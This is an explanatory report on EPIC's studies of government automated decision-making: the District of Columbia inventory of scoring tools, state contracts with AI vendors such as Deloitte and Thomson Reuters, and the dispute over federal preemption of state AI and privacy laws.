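# EPIC's reports on automated decision-making under Alan Butler: Screened and Scored, Outsourced and Automated, and Generating Harms

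## EPIC, Alan Butler and the making of the reports

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), founded in 1994, is a nonprofit research and advocacy organization in Washington, D.C., that works on privacy, open government and civil liberties. Alan Butler, a lawyer, has led it since 2020. Under him, EPIC's staff have published several reports on software that evaluates people or generates content. *Screened & Scored in the District of Columbia* (2022) covers the automated decision-making systems that city agencies use. *Outsourced & Automated* (2023) covers the contracts through which states buy such systems from private vendors. *Generating Harms* (2023, with a second report in 2024) covers generative AI, which produces text, images and sound.

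Much of EPIC's work starts from unpublished government documents, which it seeks through requests under freedom of information laws and sometimes through lawsuits. EPIC's *Screening & Scoring*, the page of the project that produced the D.C. report, lists some of the results. A suit against the Justice Department yielded hundreds of pages on risk assessment and predictive policing, and revealed a report to the White House previously unknown to the public. Requests in six states produced test results and technical specifications for TrueAllele, a DNA analysis program. Law enforcement had used its results to establish guilt while defendants had no access to the source code.

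EPIC has also asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, to investigate the hiring-software company HireVue and Airbnb's "trustworthiness" scores, and it has asked the D.C. attorney general to act against five companies that monitor online exams. It comments on proposed rules and testifies before legislatures. So the same organization obtains the records, writes the reports and campaigns for the remedies. *Screened & Scored in D.C.*, EPIC's web page for the D.C. study, links to both the released records and EPIC's 2022 testimony for a D.C. bill against discrimination by algorithms. This advocacy is no reason to doubt the documents, but it is a reason to notice when a report moves from what a contract contains to what harm the contract will do.

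### One scored decision

The D.C. Department of Human Services has a contract with Pondera, a subsidiary of Thomson Reuters, for a tool called FraudCaster. Records that EPIC (2021) obtained through a freedom of information request show that the tool tracks the location history of people who receive food stamps, combines it with data from the department and third parties, and gives each person a score. Traveling long distances is one factor that may make a person look riskier, so the score of a recipient who regularly crosses the region to shop near a sick relative may rise although she has done nothing wrong.

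FraudCaster is an automated decision-making system, meaning software that makes, or helps an official make, a decision about a person. EPIC defines this category broadly, from simple scoresheets to machine learning, so its counts include systems that are not AI models. The number FraudCaster gives the resident is a risk score, an estimate of how likely someone is to do something, in this case commit fraud. Other parts of the D.C. government use similar scores to estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or a public housing applicant is to pay rent late.

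A validation study tests whether a tool's predictions hold for the people it scores. In D.C., it would compare recipients' scores with what investigators later found out about them. An audit is broader and examines a system's data, accuracy and bias. Thomas McBrien, who co-wrote the D.C. report, explained in Route Fifty's *How to reduce citizen harm from automated decision systems* (2022) that both are needed because a tool can be accurate for one population and less accurate for another. He called an outside audit before an agency starts using a system "the gold standard," and wanted periodic audits afterwards because the world that a model describes keeps changing.

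Data minimization is the rule that an organization may collect and use only the personal data it needs to provide a service. Under this rule, the department would have to show why it needs a record of where people travel to run a food program. A private right of action is a legal right that lets people who suffer harm sue on their own behalf. Without one, our resident would depend on an official to take up her case.

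Someone contesting a score would first have to learn that it exists. WTOP's *Report on 'automated decision making' in DC raises questions about accuracy, fairness* (2022) relayed the D.C. study's comparison with a judge, whose decision leaves a paper trail and can be appealed. People rarely get much information about how a scoring system works, so its output is hard to contest.

### Butler and the reports' authors

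Butler joined EPIC in 2011 and managed its litigation, including its amicus program, which submits briefs in other parties' cases. According to EPIC's profile, *Alan Butler*, he has argued privacy and open-government cases in two federal appeals courts and in the supreme courts of New Mexico and New Jersey. The U.S. Supreme Court cited one of his briefs in *Riley v. California*, the unanimous decision that protects cell phones from warrantless searches. He was interim executive director during 2020 and, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's witness biography, *Alan Butler*, became executive director in 2021.

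EPIC staff wrote the reports. *Screened & Scored*, which EPIC (2022) released on November 1, 2022 after 14 months of legal research, interviews and records requests, had four authors. McBrien was then a law fellow at EPIC. Digital Government Hub, an online library on public services, also lists Enid Zhou, an EPIC lawyer, as an author, and another page on the site lists Virginia Eubanks, EPIC's scholar in residence. Eubanks moderated a panel on the report's themes, where Ben Winters, then EPIC counsel, represented the organization.

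*Outsourced & Automated* has a single author, Grant Fergusson, who held an Equal Justice Works fellowship. Fergusson (2023) credits nine colleagues with contributions and thanks outside groups, including a large public employees' union and Legal Aid of Arkansas. *Generating Harms* lists a staff team and opens with an introduction signed by Winters. Neither report credits Butler as a contributor, so although he ran the organization that published them, it would be a mistake to quote their sentences as his. EPIC's staff list in August 2026 still included McBrien and Zhou, with Butler at its head.

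### What Butler has argued himself

On June 13, 2024 Butler sat on a White House panel about AI in government services. According to EPIC's summary (EPIC, 2024), he argued that agencies need public support to improve their services, and that they earn the public's trust through transparency, accountability and privacy protection. He thought the Privacy Act and the E-Government Act, both decades old, already provided a framework, but that Congress should strengthen them and agencies should comply with them better. He said an agency that buys or builds AI has to do more than publish notices about the files it keeps and write "weak impact assessments." This was a shrewd argument to make to officials, because it presents privacy as something they need for their own purposes. But EPIC's summary gives no evidence that stronger safeguards raise trust or that trust improves services.

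A year later, Butler presented more specific proposals to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. In *Protecting the Virtual You*, his testimony of July 30, 2025, he attacked the "notice and choice" model, in which a company discloses what it will do with personal data and treats the user's acceptance as consent. He argued that disclosure sets no limit, because a company can list every purpose it can think of, and that choice means little when people cannot do without the service. He wanted a data minimization rule that ties collection to the product the person asked for. He cited Virginia's 2021 privacy law as a cautionary example because it ties collection to the purposes a company discloses, so a longer privacy policy permits more collection.

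He also wanted a private right of action in addition to enforcement by federal and state officials, arguing that data collection is too vast for government alone to police. In Illinois, where a 2008 law on biometric data lets individuals sue, litigation led the facial recognition company Clearview AI to stop selling its system to private companies.

Most of this testimony concerns advertising and data brokers, but it is relevant to city benefits offices because of the vendors they use. In Route Fifty, McBrien's first recommendation to agencies was to write data minimization into their contracts. His second was to monitor where the data goes, since some vendors share it with a parent company or sell it.

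Butler asked Congress to set minimum privacy standards that states may exceed. He listed nine federal privacy statutes that work this way, among them the Fair Credit Reporting Act. His evidence on the states is mixed. Nineteen had passed general privacy laws since 2018, and when EPIC and the U.S. PIRG Education Fund graded them, eight got an F and none got an A. Butler blamed industry lobbying for the Virginia model, but he saw signs of recent change in Maryland's stricter law and in the fact that no new state adopted the Virginia model in 2025. On that record, the case for leaving states free rests mainly on what a few of them have recently started to do.

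### The preemption dispute

Preemption is federal law or policy that overrides or blocks state law. It matters to EPIC's reports because many of their remedies require state action. In January, EPIC (2026) announced that it would expand its policy and enforcement work in the states. Forbes (2026), an EPIC clerk, later used *Outsourced & Automated* as a starting point for changes to how Maine buys technology in *Protecting Privacy Through Stronger Procurement Policy*.

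In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. Butler (2025) wrote in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*, an article for Tech Policy Press, that a president cannot void a state law and that the order was a tacit admission that Congress would not do so either. That summer, 99 senators had voted against a ten-year moratorium on state AI enforcement. In the order, Trump threatened states with the loss of some federal broadband money, which Butler assumed the Commerce Department had no power to withhold on such grounds. Trump also asked the Federal Communications Commission for a disclosure standard that Butler thought lay outside its authority. The order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, but in Butler's view the department had no standing to sue over them directly and would probably join companies'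 cases instead.

He was more worried about Congress. House versions of two children's online safety bills would have barred any state law that "relates to" their provisions. He argued that courts could read that phrase as overriding state privacy law in general, because nearly every rule for technology companies relates to their data or design practices.

There is a serious case for a single national standard. In his testimony to the hearing *AI at a Crossroads*, Adam Thierer urged Congress to act promptly on a national framework. He warned that states were importing European-style regulation, with detailed rules that could be even more costly and confusing than the European Union's, and that national security and small business growth were at stake. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025), in a letter for the hearing at which Butler testified, asked for a national privacy law with strong preemption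 so that Americans have the same protection everywhere. The Center for Data Innovation's *Why Objections to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws Are Wrong* (2025) adds that much of what people call AI harm is already illegal. Discrimination breaks the law whether a company decides "using AI, Excel, or a dartboard." On this view, states should keep enforcing their general laws and stop telling developers how to build technology.

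That last argument bears most directly on EPIC's reports, and there are two replies to it. The first, published in Just Security, is that when plaintiffs invoke general law, AI companies answer that it does not apply to them. In suits over suicides and violence, chatbot developers have argued that a chatbot is a service and so falls outside product liability, and that they owe no duty of care to users who turn to it for therapy. The second reply comes from the food stamp example. A ban on discrimination is of little use to someone who does not know that a program has scored her, so rules on notice and testing protect people in ways the general ban alone cannot.

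The Carnegie Endowment (2025) took a middle position. It found the case for federal action strongest for the development of AI models, which is a national industry. It thought universal preemption was probably unnecessary because no single state was about to set national policy. Colorado, the one state with a sweeping law, was already reconsidering it.

Most of Butler's legal claims remain untested. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press story from June, found that states had introduced more AI bills than the year before and that the White House gave no indication it had taken a state to court. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), however, lists two suits over Colorado's AI Act, one from the Justice Department and one from Elon Musk's company xAI. Colorado replaced the act in May,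 before a court had ruled on either suit, with a law that relies mainly on notice, so a state can evidently retreat without valid preemption. EPIC complained that the new version drops "many important safety and testing requirements."

In July the FTC proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would implicitly override a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the agency has no authority to preempt state law.

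Congress is considering several privacy and AI proposals. Caitriona Fitzgerald, EPIC's deputy director, opposed a House privacy bill in EPIC's *Testimony on H.R. 8413, the SECURE Data Act*, arguing that weak rules with broad preemption are worse than no federal law. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a Senate draft that would give AI companies a duty of care and override state AI laws. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a three-year bar on state laws "targeting the development of AI models," according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

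Their bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. According to Broadband Breakfast, it would leave alone state procurement and rules for organizations that use AI. This distinction matters a lot for EPIC's reports. A state could still demand an audit as a condition of buying a fraud-scoring tool, but the bill looks much more likely to block a law like the one Illinois legislators passed this year, which makes developers of large models hire an independent auditor.

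On November 19, Trahan called for "floor preemption," which would let more protective state laws stand. Butler asked the Senate for something close to this in 2025. Nobody has settled who would judge whether a state law is more protective. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) expect the patchwork of state laws to survive the change in control, though they think a federal standard could result.

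## Screened and Scored: automated systems in D.C. agencies

EPIC chose the District of Columbia for its 2022 study because its office is there, co-author Thomas McBrien told Route Fifty. The choice was practical rather than based on sampling, and McBrien could not say how common automated decision-making systems are in other state and local governments.

The researchers made more than 20 open-records requests, according to Digital Government Hub's library entry on the report, *Screened & Scored in the District of Columbia*. In one dated June 25, 2021, EPIC (2021) asked the Department of Human Services for documents on contractors' software that screens applicants, checks eligibility or detects fraud. EPIC had the department's contract for its food stamp fraud scores by July 19. Other agencies were much slower. At one point, EPIC's *Screened & Scored in D.C.* listed four that had not yet responded: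 the public schools, the child welfare agency, the Department of Transportation and the Department of Health Care Finance.

The finished report has four case studies, two vignettes and a table of 29 tools at about 20 agencies. The vignettes follow residents named Juan Hernandez and CeeCee Montgomery, and EPIC said they were meant to capture what automated screening feels like. They can help a reader see how several systems affect one person's life, but they don't show how often this happens.

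### Counting the tools

The online version of the table has 27 rows. Two of them, for the youth rehabilitation agency and the Sentencing Commission, each name a pair of instruments, and splitting those pairs gives 29. That tally is reasonable, but it depends on what counts as one tool. Pondera's FraudCaster and CaseTracker, for example, are also a pair, and they appear in two rows because two agencies use them.

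The bigger problem is how different the entries are. The University of the District of Columbia has a program that predicts which students are unlikely to graduate. The Department of Buildings has an algorithm that picks houses to inspect, using factors such as a building's age and the landlord's past violations. The contracting office buys scores for companies that bid for city work, and the forensic laboratory matches fingerprints. EdScape is a set of charts and datasets that help officials and the public see where the city needs more school capacity, which does not seem to involve a decision about anyone. Only about half of the entries describe tools that score or assess individual people.

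The list is also incomplete. Route Fifty reported that many agencies refused to share information because companies claimed trade secrets or other commercial protections. The list has no entry for the public schools or the child welfare agency, two of the agencies that had not answered. Screened and Scored says automated systems "assign children to schools," but no row in the online table covers school assignment. EPIC also posted the manual for a youth risk inventory that is not in the table. The figure of 29 is a count of what EPIC could find under a wide definition.

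### The pretrial risk score

The pretrial risk assessment has some of the strongest evidence of any tool in the table. EPIC lists its user as a D.C. department, but the D.C. Pretrial Services Agency is part of the federal executive branch. It serves both the local Superior Court and the federal district court in the city.

After an arrest, the agency's staff interview the defendant, look up any criminal history and collect a drug test. According to a session summary from the Criminal Justice Coordinating Council (CJCC), a forum for local and federal agencies, they enter the information into a case management system, which automatically computes a score. In *PSA's Risk Assessment Ensures Fair Administration of Pretrial Justice* (2022), the agency says the tool uses 43 factors from five groups: criminal history, the current charge, the person's status in the criminal justice system, drug test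 results and social or demographic attributes. The software weights each factor and adds up the results to estimate the defendant's likelihood of missing a court date and of being arrested again before trial.

The agency then turns the numbers into risk levels, which it uses to recommend release conditions. The judge sees the recommendations, hears the prosecutor and the defense, and decides. Under the D.C. Pretrial Services Agency's *Strategic Plan* (2026), defendants at lower and medium risk keep in touch with an officer by phone, by video or in person. Those at higher risk meet more often, mostly in person, and may have to wear a GPS device.

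Judges concurred with the D.C. Pretrial Services Agency's initial recommendations 83 percent of the time in fiscal year 2025, up from 69 percent two years earlier, according to the agency's *Fiscal Year 2027 CBJ* (2026), its budget request to Congress. This makes errors in the score a practical concern, though it doesn't prove that the score drives the outcome, since judges might have set the same conditions without it.

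The agency says that it never uses risk levels as a basis for detention, but a score can still lead to detention indirectly. A defendant whose score is too high gets stricter supervision, and therefore more rules to break. If the defendant breaks them, the agency can ask the court for sanctions, including revoking release.

EPIC again objects mainly to secrecy. According to WTOP, it thought secrecy made the accuracy of such systems hard to judge. For this tool, though, EPIC (2020) had already obtained a 2019 validation study and a report on predictive bias through a records request. The documents showed that the agency had cut the number of factors from 70 to 43 and put more emphasis on recent charges. The validation study rated the tool's predictive ability "sufficient," a modest grade for a tool that affects people's liberty.

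The evaluator found that scores and misconduct rates both differ by race, but that a given score corresponds to about the same misconduct rate for Black and white defendants. This is a strength, but the tool's mistakes could still affect one group much more than the other.

Suppose a tool sorts two groups of 1,000 defendants each into high and low risk. In both groups, police rearrest 30 percent of the high-risk people and 10 percent of the low-risk people. But the first group has 500 high-risk people and the second has 200. In the first group, 350 of the 800 people who avoid rearrest had a high-risk label, or 44 percent. In the second, 140 of the 860 people who avoid rearrest had one, or 16 percent. Among defendants who avoid rearrest, those in the first group are therefore far more likely to face strict supervision, even though the high-risk label corresponds to the same rearrest rate in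 both groups.

These numbers are invented, and the real D.C. figures may be much less lopsided. The agency says the differences in error it found were small compared with those reported elsewhere, but its statement gives no figures. Another concern is that the tool predicts arrests, which depend partly on where the police are. If officers watch one neighborhood more closely, they will arrest its residents more often for the same conduct, and a score that predicts those arrests will look accurate.

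The agency calls its evaluator independent, but EPIC wrote in 2020 that Maxarth, a contractor, had both developed and validated the instrument. According to *PSA's Risk Assessment Validation Project* (2013), Maxarth and the Urban Institute, a research organization, had delivered an earlier version in 2012. If EPIC is right, the evaluator was independent of the agency but was checking its own work, which falls short of the outside audit that McBrien recommends.

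Defense lawyers' more immediate problem is their lack of access to score information. An audience member who raised this at the CJCC session was told that a records request might produce it, which is little help to a lawyer whose client is in court that day. NAPSA, the national association of pretrial agencies, recommends tools that are transparent, not-for-profit and locally validated. D.C.'s tool does well on local validation because its designers built it on D.C. data. Its list of factors is public, but access to individual scores is its weak point.

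A fair assessment of the tool also has to consider what would replace it. EPIC's report says people deserve to know whether these systems are fair "compared to possible alternatives." Route Fifty's *Risk Assessments Used in Criminal Justice Systems Too Often Clouded By Bias* (2019) described a dispute in Philadelphia, where the district attorney and the chief public defender withdrew their support for a planned algorithm because of concerns about transparency and racial bias. City leaders answered that no major jurisdiction had eliminated cash bail without some form of risk assessment. D.C. has used one since 1967. In the five years before the agency's 2022 statement, the local court released over 93 percent of arrestees without a financial bond, and about 88 percent of those released were not rearrested. The tool may account for only part of this result, because the law already requires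 the agency to recommend the least restrictive conditions that will do. Still, critics who want to abolish the score should explain why a judge's unaided impression, or a bond that a poor defendant cannot pay, would be fairer.

The agency still uses the tool. It planned a new validation study for 2023, started it during fiscal year 2024 and finished the initial work early in fiscal year 2025. The study looked at whether different weights, or more attention to past firearm arrests, would improve the predictions. As of June 2026, the agency had not yet carried out the study's recommendations. Since 2023, it has used a separate instrument for defendants in federal court, who make up about 5 percent of the people it supervises.

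### Ranking people for housing

The Vulnerability Index and Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool, or VI-SPDAT, is a questionnaire that scores how vulnerable a homeless person is. OrgCode Consulting developed it, and EPIC's table lists it under D.C.'s Interagency Council on Homelessness. Case workers use the score to help decide who gets housing assistance first and what kind they get.

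A high score helps applicants here, whereas the usual worry about risk scores is that a high one will hurt them. An applicant who plays down her problems in front of a stranger could therefore lose priority for housing. As a partial safeguard, the case worker can use a longer assessment, the SPDAT, if someone seems highly vulnerable but scores too low to qualify for permanent supportive housing. But this only works if the case worker already suspects that the first score is wrong.

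EPIC's general complaint about secrecy is fairly strong when applied to people living on the street, but the evidence about D.C. is thin. EPIC posted about three dozen records from its requests, and none has the VI-SPDAT questionnaire in its title. The questionnaire also lacks an obvious test like the one for the pretrial score, where researchers can count missed court dates. Researchers could track how many of the people it ranked low were later hospitalized, but even a bad result wouldn't be enough to show that the questionnaire does harm, because any method turns someone away when there are fewer homes than applicants. They would also have to show that a waiting list or a case worker's own judgment would do better.

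### ShotSpotter

ShotSpotter's acoustic sensors in public places pick up loud noises, and its software identifies likely gunshots and estimates where they came from, without scoring individuals. The company, now called SoundThinking, alerts the Metropolitan Police Department, which sends officers.

According to WTOP, EPIC objected that police put the sensors "almost exclusively in Black and brown neighborhoods" and that alerts in other cities have often led to no evidence of a gun crime. A false alert sends officers who expect an armed suspect into a community already at higher risk of police violence. EPIC concluded that the system could contribute to violence instead of reducing it.

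ShotSpotter replied that police choose the coverage areas using objective, historical data on shootings and homicides. It later told the Investigative Reporting Workshop that sensors go where gun violence is greatest and that the system operates in all seven of D.C.'s police districts "without bias." The Workshop compared its D.C. findings with a 2024 investigation by journalists who had analyzed a leaked list of more than 25,000 sensor locations worldwide. Most of those sensors were in low-income communities of color.

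The company and its critics can both be right about placement, because police districts are large enough that sensors can be in all seven and still cluster in certain neighborhoods. The company's reply is also stronger than it would be for a tool that relied on drug arrests, because police usually learn of a homicide wherever it happens. But good reasons for placing the sensors don't make the alerts accurate, and EPIC's more serious charge is about what happens after an alert.

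On that point EPIC relied on studies from other cities, which need careful interpretation. Someone may have fired a gun even if officers find no shell casings or victims, so the share of alerts without evidence is an upper limit on false alarms. D.C. could learn more from its own records. Under its 2021 contract, the company must give police a monthly inventory of sensor locations, a list of the shots it reported and a report of problems with the system. D.C. could begin a validation study by matching the list of shots against what officers found at each scene. Comparing shootings and police stops before and after the sensors arrived would give better evidence of whether they make anyone safer.

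### What an inventory can show

EPIC's announcement of the report said that D.C.'s systems "are often flawed, harming those most in need." Screened and Scored itself says, more cautiously, that because people get so little information, "it is hard to determine whether these systems are accurate." These statements conflict, because outsiders who can't tell whether the tools are accurate can't justifiably say that they are often flawed.

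Showing that a system harms people requires evidence that it produced a wrong result, that an official relied on that result, and that somebody was worse off than under the alternative. A table of names and purposes contains none of this evidence. The pretrial records contain some of it, so they are more useful than the other entries. It would also help to know how many people each tool affects, because an inventory gives the same space to a rarely used system as to one that scores thousands of people a year.

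EPIC's argument is stronger on due process, the principle that government must not take away a person's rights or benefits arbitrarily. A resident cannot contest a hidden score, whether or not the score is wrong. The agencies' refusals to disclose information support this claim. EPIC, a research organization with lawyers, spent 14 months requesting information and still received incomplete answers, so an ordinary applicant has little chance of getting them.

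### Recommendations and reception

McBrien told Route Fifty that agencies should minimize data, control what vendors later do with it, audit systems for accuracy and bias, and disclose which systems they use. He wanted agencies to inform the public and also tell each affected person when an algorithm had informed a decision, since those people "are often the first ones to realize when there's a problem." The article cited the Pittsburgh Task Force on Public Algorithms, which wanted agencies to publish a proposed system's purpose, data and likely harms. Screened and Scored also advised agencies not to depend wholly on automated results, according to MeriTalk SLG, a trade publication.

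Individual notice looks like the most useful of these for the three tools above. A defendant who saw her score and the factors behind it could point out a wrong entry in her criminal history. A homeless applicant could say that the questionnaire had missed something. Notice would help much less with ShotSpotter, where an audit matters more because the people at risk from a false alert may not know that a sensor detected anything.

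McBrien also asked agencies to consider doing without such software. He said some spend "enormous amounts of money" repairing systems when they could have hired more caseworkers. That is plausible, but to compare the two, an agency would need to know how accurate and consistent its caseworkers are. Caseworkers' decisions can also be biased and hard to challenge.

The press mostly relayed the findings. WTOP included ShotSpotter's account of its coverage areas, while MeriTalk SLG summarized the report without a response from the city or the vendors. None of the coverage from WTOP, MeriTalk SLG, or Route Fifty added a documented case of a resident harmed by one of the tools. Washington Lawyer's *Algorithmic Accountability* (2024) still cited EPIC's count of "nearly 30" systems a year and a half later. The inventory seems to have lasted as a reference, although a list from 2022 will become less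 reliable as agencies change their software.

### The Stop Discrimination by Algorithms Act

While EPIC was doing its research, the D.C. Council was considering a bill on the same subject, the Stop Discrimination by Algorithms Act (B24-0558). The bill reached the Council in December 2021, and members debated it in September 2022. EPIC's *Testimony on The Stop Discrimination by Algorithms Act (D.C.)* (2022), submitted that October, strongly supported the bill as "a landmark step" that would limit the most dangerous systems and update civil rights protections.

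Much of the argument was about private companies. *Testimony on DC's Stop Discrimination by Algorithms Act of 2021*, from the research and advocacy group Upturn, focused on background checks. Upturn had studied job applications and found that many required applicants to agree to a check without telling them what it would cover or how the employer would use it. Upturn also said that almost everyone looking for a home in D.C. has to go through tenant screening for each unit they apply for. Sight Magazine quoted a warning that screening based on things such as old convictions was making it harder for low-income renters and people with housing vouchers to find a home in the city.

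Businesses would likely object that the bill would be costly to follow and would duplicate existing law. EPIC, a supporter, told the Council that the bill was clear and would not put "an unreasonable onus on businesses," but the burden would depend on who had to do the checking. A small landlord who buys a finished screening report cannot test the vendor's formula. The Center for Data Innovation's argument from existing discrimination law would also support the duplication objection, but Upturn's findings on undisclosed checks strengthen the case for notice rules.

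In late 2022, Sight Magazine reported that Ben Winters of EPIC thought regulatory action was likely within a year, but the D.C. bill did not pass. Its supporters reintroduced it as B25-0114 for the Council session that ran through 2024, and it appears not to have become law then either. Even if it had, it could hardly have applied to the pretrial risk score, because the Council has no authority over the federal agency that uses it.

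## Outsourced and Automated: state contracts with AI vendors

EPIC's lawyers found more automated systems in D.C. than they had expected, so they turned to the states and the companies that sell such systems. EPIC sent open-records requests to agencies in 27 states and D.C., searched contracting databases in all 50 states, interviewed agency employees, and corresponded with legal aid organizations. *Outsourced & Automated* (Fergusson, 2023) reports that EPIC found 621 contracts, which it valued at about $720 million.

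EPIC sent its requests to agencies that news reports, lawsuits or contracting databases had already linked to AI. The study therefore can't show what share of agencies use AI, and Fergusson doesn't claim that it does. Of the 47 agencies he lists as receiving requests, 21 produced no responsive documents. One of these was Michigan's unemployment agency, whose fraud software is the worst case in the report. EPIC had asked for validation studies and internal policies as well as contracts. It filled many of the gaps from public databases, which are a better source for what a state agreed to pay than for whether a system works.

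The definition is as broad as in the D.C. study, so the list includes fraud scoring and eligibility screening, as well as software that extracts text from documents and a $9,500 COVID-19 alert app in North Dakota.

### Three routes to a contract

In competitive bidding, an agency publishes a request for proposals, vendors submit bids, and the agency picks one and negotiates the details. Fergusson considers this the most transparent route, but he thinks it favors large vendors, which can spend more on their bids and have more data to train their systems.

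Most states also let agencies skip competitive bidding for routine services, low-cost purchases and emergencies. During the pandemic, states quickly had to administer a new federal program for unemployed workers, and Deloitte was the first company with a system for it. Deloitte adapted uFACTS, its software for unemployment claims, which checks applicants' identity, looks for fraud and evaluates eligibility. The software can sometimes lead to a rejection without human review. According to Fergusson, at least eight states hired Deloitte without competitive bidding, for over $410 million.

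The $410 million figure rests on a 2022 article by the journalist Thomas Brewster, and EPIC's table of contracts gives it little support. Deloitte's entries add up to about $193 million, and EPIC marks none of them as an emergency purchase. The two contracts that Fergusson cites as further examples, in Illinois and Michigan, appear in the table as competitive bids, and the Michigan one dates from 2023. The only entry with a COVID-19 exemption is an $854,329 contract between Illinois and Thomson Reuters. The table is incomplete, however, so it doesn't refute the figure.

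Most of the 621 contracts came through cooperative purchasing, in which one state negotiates a master contract and other states buy from it. The National Association of State Procurement Officials (NASPO) usually organizes these deals, and Utah led the negotiations for many of the products on EPIC's list. In *How State Governments Should Purchase AI*, a memo for the Federation of American Scientists, Kim and Kesari (2026) found that more than four in five of the contracts on EPIC's list went through NASPO's program.

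Fergusson objects that this route puts AI into dozens of agencies without a competitive bid. Kim and Kesari, however, define it as one in which the first state holds a competition and the others skip it. If so, the lack of competition is a smaller problem than the lack of further review, because an agency that buys from the master contract may never check whether a fraud model suits its own residents.

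Because of cooperative purchasing, the 621 entries include many repeats. EPIC lists the same LexisNexis data-matching service, at $5,821.83, for many states, and only a few dozen entries record a deal that one agency made for itself.

### The $720 million estimate

Many master contracts have no fixed total, so EPIC assumed that every participating state bought a vendor's full range of AI products. For example, EPIC lists the products of Aisera, which sells generative AI chatbots and help-desk assistants, at $2,372,080 per state, and Fergusson writes that they are available to 40 states. Aisera would earn about $94.9 million if all 40 states bought every product, but this figure is not evidence that any state bought any of them.

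The printed table has Aisera entries for only four states, Alabama, Alaska, Arizona and California, which would total about $9.5 million. But EPIC evidently used the larger figure, since Fergusson ranks Aisera fourth among all vendors, ahead of Fast Enterprises, which has a single contract worth $88.9 million. So roughly 13 percent of the national total is Aisera's possible sales. The table also lists a $121.3 million Accenture contract in Arizona twice. The ranking suggests that EPIC counted it only once, since Accenture came third and a double count would have put it above Deloitte.

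In the appendix, Fergusson writes that state agencies "paid" vendors an estimated $720,009,232.96. EPIC's web page for the project, *Outsourced & Automated* (2023), calls the same sum a "total possible market reach," which is the accurate description. Giving the figure to the cent is misleading because so much of it is assumption.

Nine large contracts with particular agencies account for about $553 million, over three quarters of the total, and don't depend on a guess like the one for Aisera. But their prices cover much more than AI. Arizona pays Accenture to maintain its whole online benefits platform, and Deloitte's pandemic work included call centers.

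Many other entries push the total down because they list only an hourly rate or the price of a single unit, which adds almost nothing. This helps explain why ten vendors account for $715 million of the $720 million. EPIC's (2023) statement that ten vendors take "the lion's share of state AI funding" therefore partly reflects which companies publish usable prices.

### Tenant screening by RentGrow

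In StateScoop's *Nonprofit behind FTC complaint about automated fraud-detection software*, Fergusson said that vendors had often written the state contracts, and that the contracts contained little or nothing about how the algorithms worked.

Under its contract with the D.C. Housing Authority, the tenant screening company RentGrow charges $5 for a credit and Social Security check, $18 for a criminal records search, $3 for a search for court disputes with landlords and $1 for a rental payment history. A full check costs $27, but the contract doesn't set a total for the city's spending. Fergusson objects that the public can't easily see the overall cost, and he contrasts the contract with one in Iowa that capped the initial fees at $45,000.

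This is a minor fault, since the Housing Authority could publish how many checks it orders. His more serious objection is that the city buys finished reports and has no direct access to the process that produces them. If RentGrow attached a stranger's conviction to an applicant with the same name, the Housing Authority could correct that one report but couldn't easily find out how often this happens. A right to audit the service would largely solve the problem without requiring the city to own the software.

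Fergusson also writes that RentGrow buys data on applicants' social media profiles and online behavior. He cites EPIC's D.C. report and RentGrow's privacy statement for website visitors. A company can collect data about these visitors without putting it into tenant reports, so the privacy statement alone doesn't show that such data affects anyone's housing.

### FraudCaster, now Fraud Detect

D.C.'s contract for the food stamp fraud tool FraudCaster and its companion case management software was worth $929,987. Thomson Reuters bought the developer, Pondera, in 2020 and now sells the tool mainly as Fraud Detect. In January 2024, EPIC asked the FTC to investigate Fraud Detect. According to EPIC's *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2024), the software draws on social media, credit reports and housing records.

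The fraud detection system sorts people into five risk levels, according to StateScoop's *Automated public-benefit fraud detection used by states subject of new FTC complaint*. A food stamp recipient can trigger an alert by traveling 25 miles or more to a big-box store, or by checking their card balance 12 times in a year, which is once for each monthly benefit.

EPIC says Thomson Reuters has offered the software to agencies in at least 42 states, mostly through cooperative purchasing. EPIC's table lists agencies in four states and D.C. that have their own contracts. StateScoop reported that 42 states use the software, which is a stronger claim than EPIC's.

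EPIC found that under most of these contracts, Thomson Reuters keeps control of the source code, the data and the operation of the system. Illinois has a better contract, under which the state owns all work the vendor creates, apparently including predictions about individuals. But when EPIC asked Illinois for records about the software, the state withheld several as "proprietary and confidential." Vendors argue that disclosure would help fraudsters find loopholes. That is a fair reason to keep exact thresholds secret, but not error rates, which would be of little use to a fraudster.

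The best evidence on errors comes from California, where the state's unemployment agency hired Pondera in December 2020 to review 10 million claims it had already paid. Pondera flagged 1.1 million as suspicious, and the agency suspended benefits for all of them. More than 600,000, or 54 percent, turned out to be legitimate. EPIC concluded that the company's fraud determinations are wrong more often than not.

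That is true of the California flags, but the software may still have been useful. If close to half of the flagged claims really were fraudulent, the list would have been a good place for investigators to start. The damage came from suspending people's benefits before checking their claims. The state is partly to blame for that, so a rule about how agencies use a score matters as much as the score's accuracy.

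EPIC quotes a disclaimer on Thomson Reuters's website that bars customers from using the product to establish eligibility for government benefits. The company can distinguish an investigator's lead from an eligibility decision, but the difference means little to someone whose payments stop because of a flag. EPIC alleges that the company violated the ban on unfair and deceptive practices and the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which gives people rights over reports that others use to judge them. EPIC wants the FTC to issue an injunction and have the model deleted or destroyed. Later that month, Upturn (2024) filed a complaint about Deloitte's software for deciding who qualifies for Medicaid.

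### MiDAS in Michigan

In 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began using MiDAS, a system from Fast Enterprises that handled claims and looked for fraud. Fergusson describes three faults. The software flagged applicants for fraud if they left a field blank. It used people's entire income in calculations that called for individual paychecks, which produced more false flags. The questionnaire for disputing an accusation came prefilled with answers that would get the person flagged again.

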